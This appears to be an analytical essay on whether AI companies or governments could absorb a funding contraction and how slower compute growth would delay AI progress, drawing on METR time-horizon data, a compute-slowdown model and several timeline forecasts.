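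These promises are large, but they protect Nvidia's own sales, and Nvidia chose not to extend them to everyone. When CoreWeave's bonds fell, Jensen Huang said he did not think CoreWeave needed Nvidia's money, according to 赵. Nvidia returned $28.1bn to its shareholders in the quarter to October, so it had cash to spare.

Nvidia could not make up for a large cut in hyperscaler spending. If the four largest hyperscalers halved their planned spending of about $730bn a year, the gap would be about $365bn. Nvidia's profit is running at about $260bn a year, and it would fall quickly if its biggest customers stopped buying. The hyperscalers are poorly placed to rescue others, since all of them except Microsoft are already spending more than their businesses bring in. A cash-rich company can save one project when the rest of the industry is healthy, but in a general contraction most of the possible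 rescuers would be short of cash for the same reason as the companies needing rescue.

Governments have different reasons to help and a different source of money. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government guarantee could make it cheaper to finance chips, then said that the company was not seeking one. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, responded that there would be no federal bailout for AI, since other companies would replace any that failed. His response leaves open what the government would do if several failed at once, or if officials feared falling behind China. Three months earlier, it had taken a stake of about 10% in the chip-maker Intel, so it is willing to own part of a struggling technology company.

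Public funding has so far been small compared with the industry's own spending. The European Union's February 2025 plan for very large AI data centres included a €20bn fund, about what the four hyperscalers spent every ten days in the third quarter of 2026. A useful American rescue would have to be many times larger, and Congress would have to approve it even though 59% of Americans, by TechRadar's figure, oppose an AI data centre in their own community.

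## What overbuilding or a funding contraction would do to AI timelines

If companies halved their spending on compute two years in a row, installed compute would keep growing but would reach about a quarter of what a continued boom would have supplied. How long that would delay very capable AI depends mainly on how much AI progress relies on growing compute. Forecasters disagree about this, and their views imply delays from a few months to many years.

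Much of the argument uses time horizons. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, defines a model's 50% time horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model should have a 50% chance of completing. METR mostly uses software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, which have clearer success criteria than much real work.

### A forecast driven by compute

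Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built the most explicit model of what slower compute growth would do. It has two equations:

*Time horizon = F(A × C)*

*Yearly improvement in A = constant × A^(1−β) × E^λ*

C is the compute that trains a model, and E is the compute that runs experiments. A measures the quality of the algorithms and doubles when better methods halve the compute a lab needs for the same result. F converts A × C, known as effective compute, into a time horizon. The exponent λ sets how much running more experiments helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

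Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If experimental compute grows steadily, A adjusts until E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, after which algorithms grow at λ/β times the rate of experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, so ten times more experimental compute eventually makes algorithms about nine times better.

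From 2019 to 2025, compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates, with horizons doubling about every seven months. In the model, this can happen only if every tenfold rise in effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor, which the three researchers estimate at about 2.8. Ten times as much compute for both training and experiments would therefore raise effective compute about 90-fold and the time horizon almost eightfold.

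It follows that growth in time horizons is proportional to growth in compute, with both measured on a logarithmic scale. Suppose compute has been quadrupling every year while horizons tripled. If compute then only doubles each year, its logarithmic growth rate halves, and horizons will grow by about 70% a year.

The second equation contains no human or AI researchers, so AI cannot speed up its own research in the model. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and regard the model as valid only until a "software-only singularity", a feedback loop in which AI improves its own software without needing more chips. With human researchers added and OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would still slow horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%.

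#### The test on open models

The researchers tested the model on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute, so the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation within each group. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%.

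Whitfill and colleagues call these results consistent with the theory but not decisive. The test also covers only the link between training compute and ability, so it can't show whether better algorithms require more experimental compute, which is the more disputed assumption.

#### The delays

One forecast of the length of tasks AI models can complete uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, models would complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the current trend suggests. At 80% reliability, they would do so seven years later than the trend suggests. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them comes after compute growth slows.

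The flattening at the top of the test data could make the delays much longer. When the researchers allowed each increase in compute to bring a smaller gain than the last, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

### Time horizons in 2026

Horizons have since grown much faster than the trend the forecast relied on. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calculated that the old trend implied a 50% horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. METR published new measurements in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, models would reach a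 working month, about 170 hours, around the middle of 2027.

Horizons that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold on the old trend. Faster compute growth explains only part of the difference. At the rates of spending growth and chip improvement given earlier, the labs' compute has probably been growing four- to fivefold a year. In the model's historical data, horizons and compute grew at nearly the same rate, which would imply four- to fivefold growth in horizons too.

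METR's time horizon measurements are uncertain. METR warned in May that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and its November update added longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Growth should therefore have slowed once models passed 30 minutes, which makes its acceleration more surprising.

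The extra growth might be temporary. One argument in *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a forum discussion, is that labs were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. The boost would end once reinforcement learning caught up with the rest of training, having moved the trend forward by less than a year. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, similarly predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested that Anthropic might have increased training compute by an unusually large amount for one model, Mythos, and so reached future abilities early. Growth had not slowed by November.

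### Longer waits at larger scale

Compute growth could slow even without a crash, because larger projects take longer. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that every tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a new model and releasing it.

| What the lab or its suppliers must do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30m | Almost none |
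| Buy chips | $30m to $1bn | About six months |
| Build a data centre | $3bn | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10bn to $30bn | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30bn | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300bn | 4 to 5 years |

Investors are unlikely to fund a thousandfold increase in compute at once without knowing what it will earn. Epoch AI expects them to fund perhaps a tenfold increase, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next. Compute would grow 3.2-fold a year if each step took two years, 2.2-fold if it took three, and 1.8-fold if it took four. Extrapolating OpenAI's growth at the time pointed to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

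So far, investors have not waited for results between steps. Lenders committed tens of billions to Anthropic's data centres before its revenue jumped, and the labs' spending has grown faster than the 2.2-fold a year that Epoch AI started from. Fast construction can also shorten the wait between steps, as it did when xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days. But a funding contraction would probably make lenders as cautious as the argument assumes. For a year or two, labs could still increase the compute for their largest training runs by taking it from other uses.

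### Research on a fixed stock of chips

The opposing view is that AI can keep improving quickly without more chips because better algorithms get more out of the same machines. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have been improving about 3.5-fold a year, though the true figure could be from about twofold to 37-fold. If that pace somehow continued with no growth in compute, time horizons would still double about every 15 months.

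Whether progress could continue depends on how much research needs growing experimental compute. Labs' budgets suggest that experiments use a great deal of compute. In one of their checks, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes a tenth of a lab's research compute and experiments take the rest. A lab that stopped adding chips would have to choose its experiments more carefully. Fast AI researchers might help by picking better ideas and wasting fewer runs.

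#### Evidence from Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

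The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more productive researchers must have become for AI to double the overall pace of AI progress. Training compute was growing no faster than before, so algorithms must have been improving two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that speedup, a factor of four to nine. Ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, so she puts the factor today at roughly ten. Anthropic's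 staff informally report a factor of about twelve.

Other evidence points to a smaller gain. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the estimate.

The version of Whitfill's model that includes researchers gives labour about two-thirds of the weight in finding better algorithms and experimental compute one-third. If compute had been tripling every year and a contraction stopped its growth, the labour going into research would have to grow about 15-fold a year to keep time horizons growing at the old pace. Anthropic's staff estimated in September 2025 that AI sped up their coding 1.25 times, and they now put the gain from internal models at about 12 times, roughly a tenfold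 rise in a little over a year. The two surveys may not measure the same thing, and staff may overestimate. If the estimates are accurate and comparable, AI labour could replace much of the lost growth in compute for as long as it kept multiplying that fast.

That calculation assumes that labour can always substitute for experiments, which may not hold when researchers have too few machines to test all their good ideas. Lorica and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, both report that METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. But METR's study is good evidence about a lab with fast-growing compute and much weaker evidence about one whose compute has stopped growing.

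#### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario of very fast AI progress, has repeatedly moved its forecasts earlier in 2026. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the "automated coder" milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

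In August the AI Futures Project added a method based on revenue. The group found that the leading AI company's annualized revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. It extrapolated this relationship and guessed how much revenue an automated coder would bring. Because the method ties revenue to capability rather than directly to the date, it can allow for slower data-centre construction. If slower construction cut the index's growth from 15 points a year to 10, for example, revenue would grow about 4.6-fold a year instead of tenfold.

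In this method, ability affects revenue, but falling revenue does not reduce compute, so the method can't predict how a funding contraction would affect progress. It could also mislead if a price war held revenue down while models kept improving. The forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which presumably excludes a financial crisis. However, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected slower growth in training compute and staff to slow progress, before counting any gains from AI-run research.

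After METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also estimated that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speedup by November 2026 below 4%.

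If they are right, a contraction that began in 2027 would have little time to matter, because chips and buildings already on order would keep arriving. But METR's report was their largest source of evidence, so their forecast shares its uncertainties.

### What a crash would do, according to those who have asked

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, guessed in 2024 that a 50% fall in AI share prices might add a couple of years to his estimate of when transformative AI would arrive. He expected start-ups without much revenue to struggle to raise money. Todd has since concluded that he underestimated the pace of AI (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). A two-year delay would now be long compared with the shortest forecasts.

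*Finance and AI Timelines*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a bear market would slow progress by forcing labs to make money, which would move people and compute from AI research to products such as customer-service agents. One reply pointed out that investors had little power to make OpenAI change course. In another, a commenter expected large technology companies or governments to carry on the work if start-ups ran out of money.

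The post's main argument treats AI for research and AI for customers as competing goals, but coding agents have since become both a large source of revenue and the tool that speeds up AI research. The expectation that richer companies would step in also looks weaker now, because most of the large cloud companies need outside money themselves.

According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment, gains in AI capabilities would depend more on better algorithms if compute growth slowed. Labs would have a stronger reason to protect their research, though they would have less money to pay for it.

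A crash would also be evidence about AI itself, and its cause would determine how much a forecast should change. If the cause were higher interest rates or a war that frightened investors, the models would be as good as before, and only the loss of compute would matter. If customers stopped paying because new models were no longer better at useful work, a forecaster should expect a longer delay than the loss of compute alone would cause.

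### Three scenarios

The scenarios below are illustrations, not forecasts. They extend the earlier example of a world with 100 units of installed compute, 60 of them added in the past year, where a dollar buys 40% more compute each year. They assume that owners retire no compute and that the labs' share of the total stays the same.

| Scenario | Compute after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
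|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue keeps pace, so spending grows 70% a year | 243 | 583 | 1,392 |
| Spending levels off and stays flat | 184 | 302 | 466 |
| Spending halves two years running, then grows 70% a year | 142 | 171 | 241 |

On the compute view, which follows Whitfill's model, an ability arrives when the labs have enough compute for it. If revenue keeps pace, the world reaches 583 units of compute after two years. If spending levels off, reaching 583 units takes about 3.6 years, so any ability that needs that much arrives about 19 months later.

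On the software view, algorithms keep improving at the same pace whatever happens to compute. The illustration assumes they improve 12-fold a year, which is about two years of progress at Whitfill's estimated rate of 3.5-fold a year (3.5 × 3.5 ≈ 12). The faster rate allows for AI doing more of the research. Losing compute then affects only training, and better algorithms soon make up for the loss.

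| Ability that would have arrived in | Compute view: spending levels off | Compute view: spending halves | Software view: spending levels off | Software view: spending halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7 months late | 24 months late | 1 month late | 2 months late |
| 2 years | 19 months late | 30 months late | 3 months late | 5 months late |
| 3 years | 34 months late | 33 months late | 5 months late | 7 months late |

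On the compute view, a long plateau in spending eventually delays AI more than a crash followed by a recovery, because the delay from the crash levels off at a little under three years while the delay from flat spending keeps growing.

The software view is more sensitive to its assumptions. If algorithms improved only 3.5-fold a year, the delays for a capability expected in two years would grow from about three and five months to about five and nine. A shortage of compute for experiments would probably also slow algorithmic progress somewhat, which would lengthen the delays further. The actual delay would therefore most likely fall between the two views' estimates.

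Both views leave out ways labs could respond. A lab could shorten its own delay by renting a larger share of the world's compute, or lengthen it by moving compute from research to paying customers. In the earlier example, that shift cut research compute by about a third, which on the compute view adds another six months of delay even if compute keeps growing at the boom's rate.

### Compute brought forward

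Overbuilding without a loss of funding at first gives buyers more compute than they would otherwise have had. Suppose one industry spends $100bn a year for four years. Another spends $150bn in each of the first two years, finds that it has built too much, and spends $50bn in each of the next two. Both spend $400bn in total. If $100bn buys 100 units of compute in the first year and a dollar buys 40% more each year after that, the overbuilder has 360 units after two years and the steady builder has 240. After four years the overbuilder has only 595 units, against 710 for the steady builder, because it bought more of its chips when a dollar bought less compute.

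Overbuilding would bring forward AI abilities that were already close. If AI progress depends mainly on compute, 50% more compute would make them arrive about six months sooner at the boom's rate of growth. Overbuilding would slightly delay abilities more than a few years away, and delay them more if the losses frightened investors away from the next round of building. If progress depends mainly on software, both effects would be smaller.

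Labs could also use the cheap spare compute from a glut to run more experiments and train larger models. If one of those models could do work that customers would pay for, as coding agents did in late 2025, demand might catch up with the excess capacity sooner than its owners expected.
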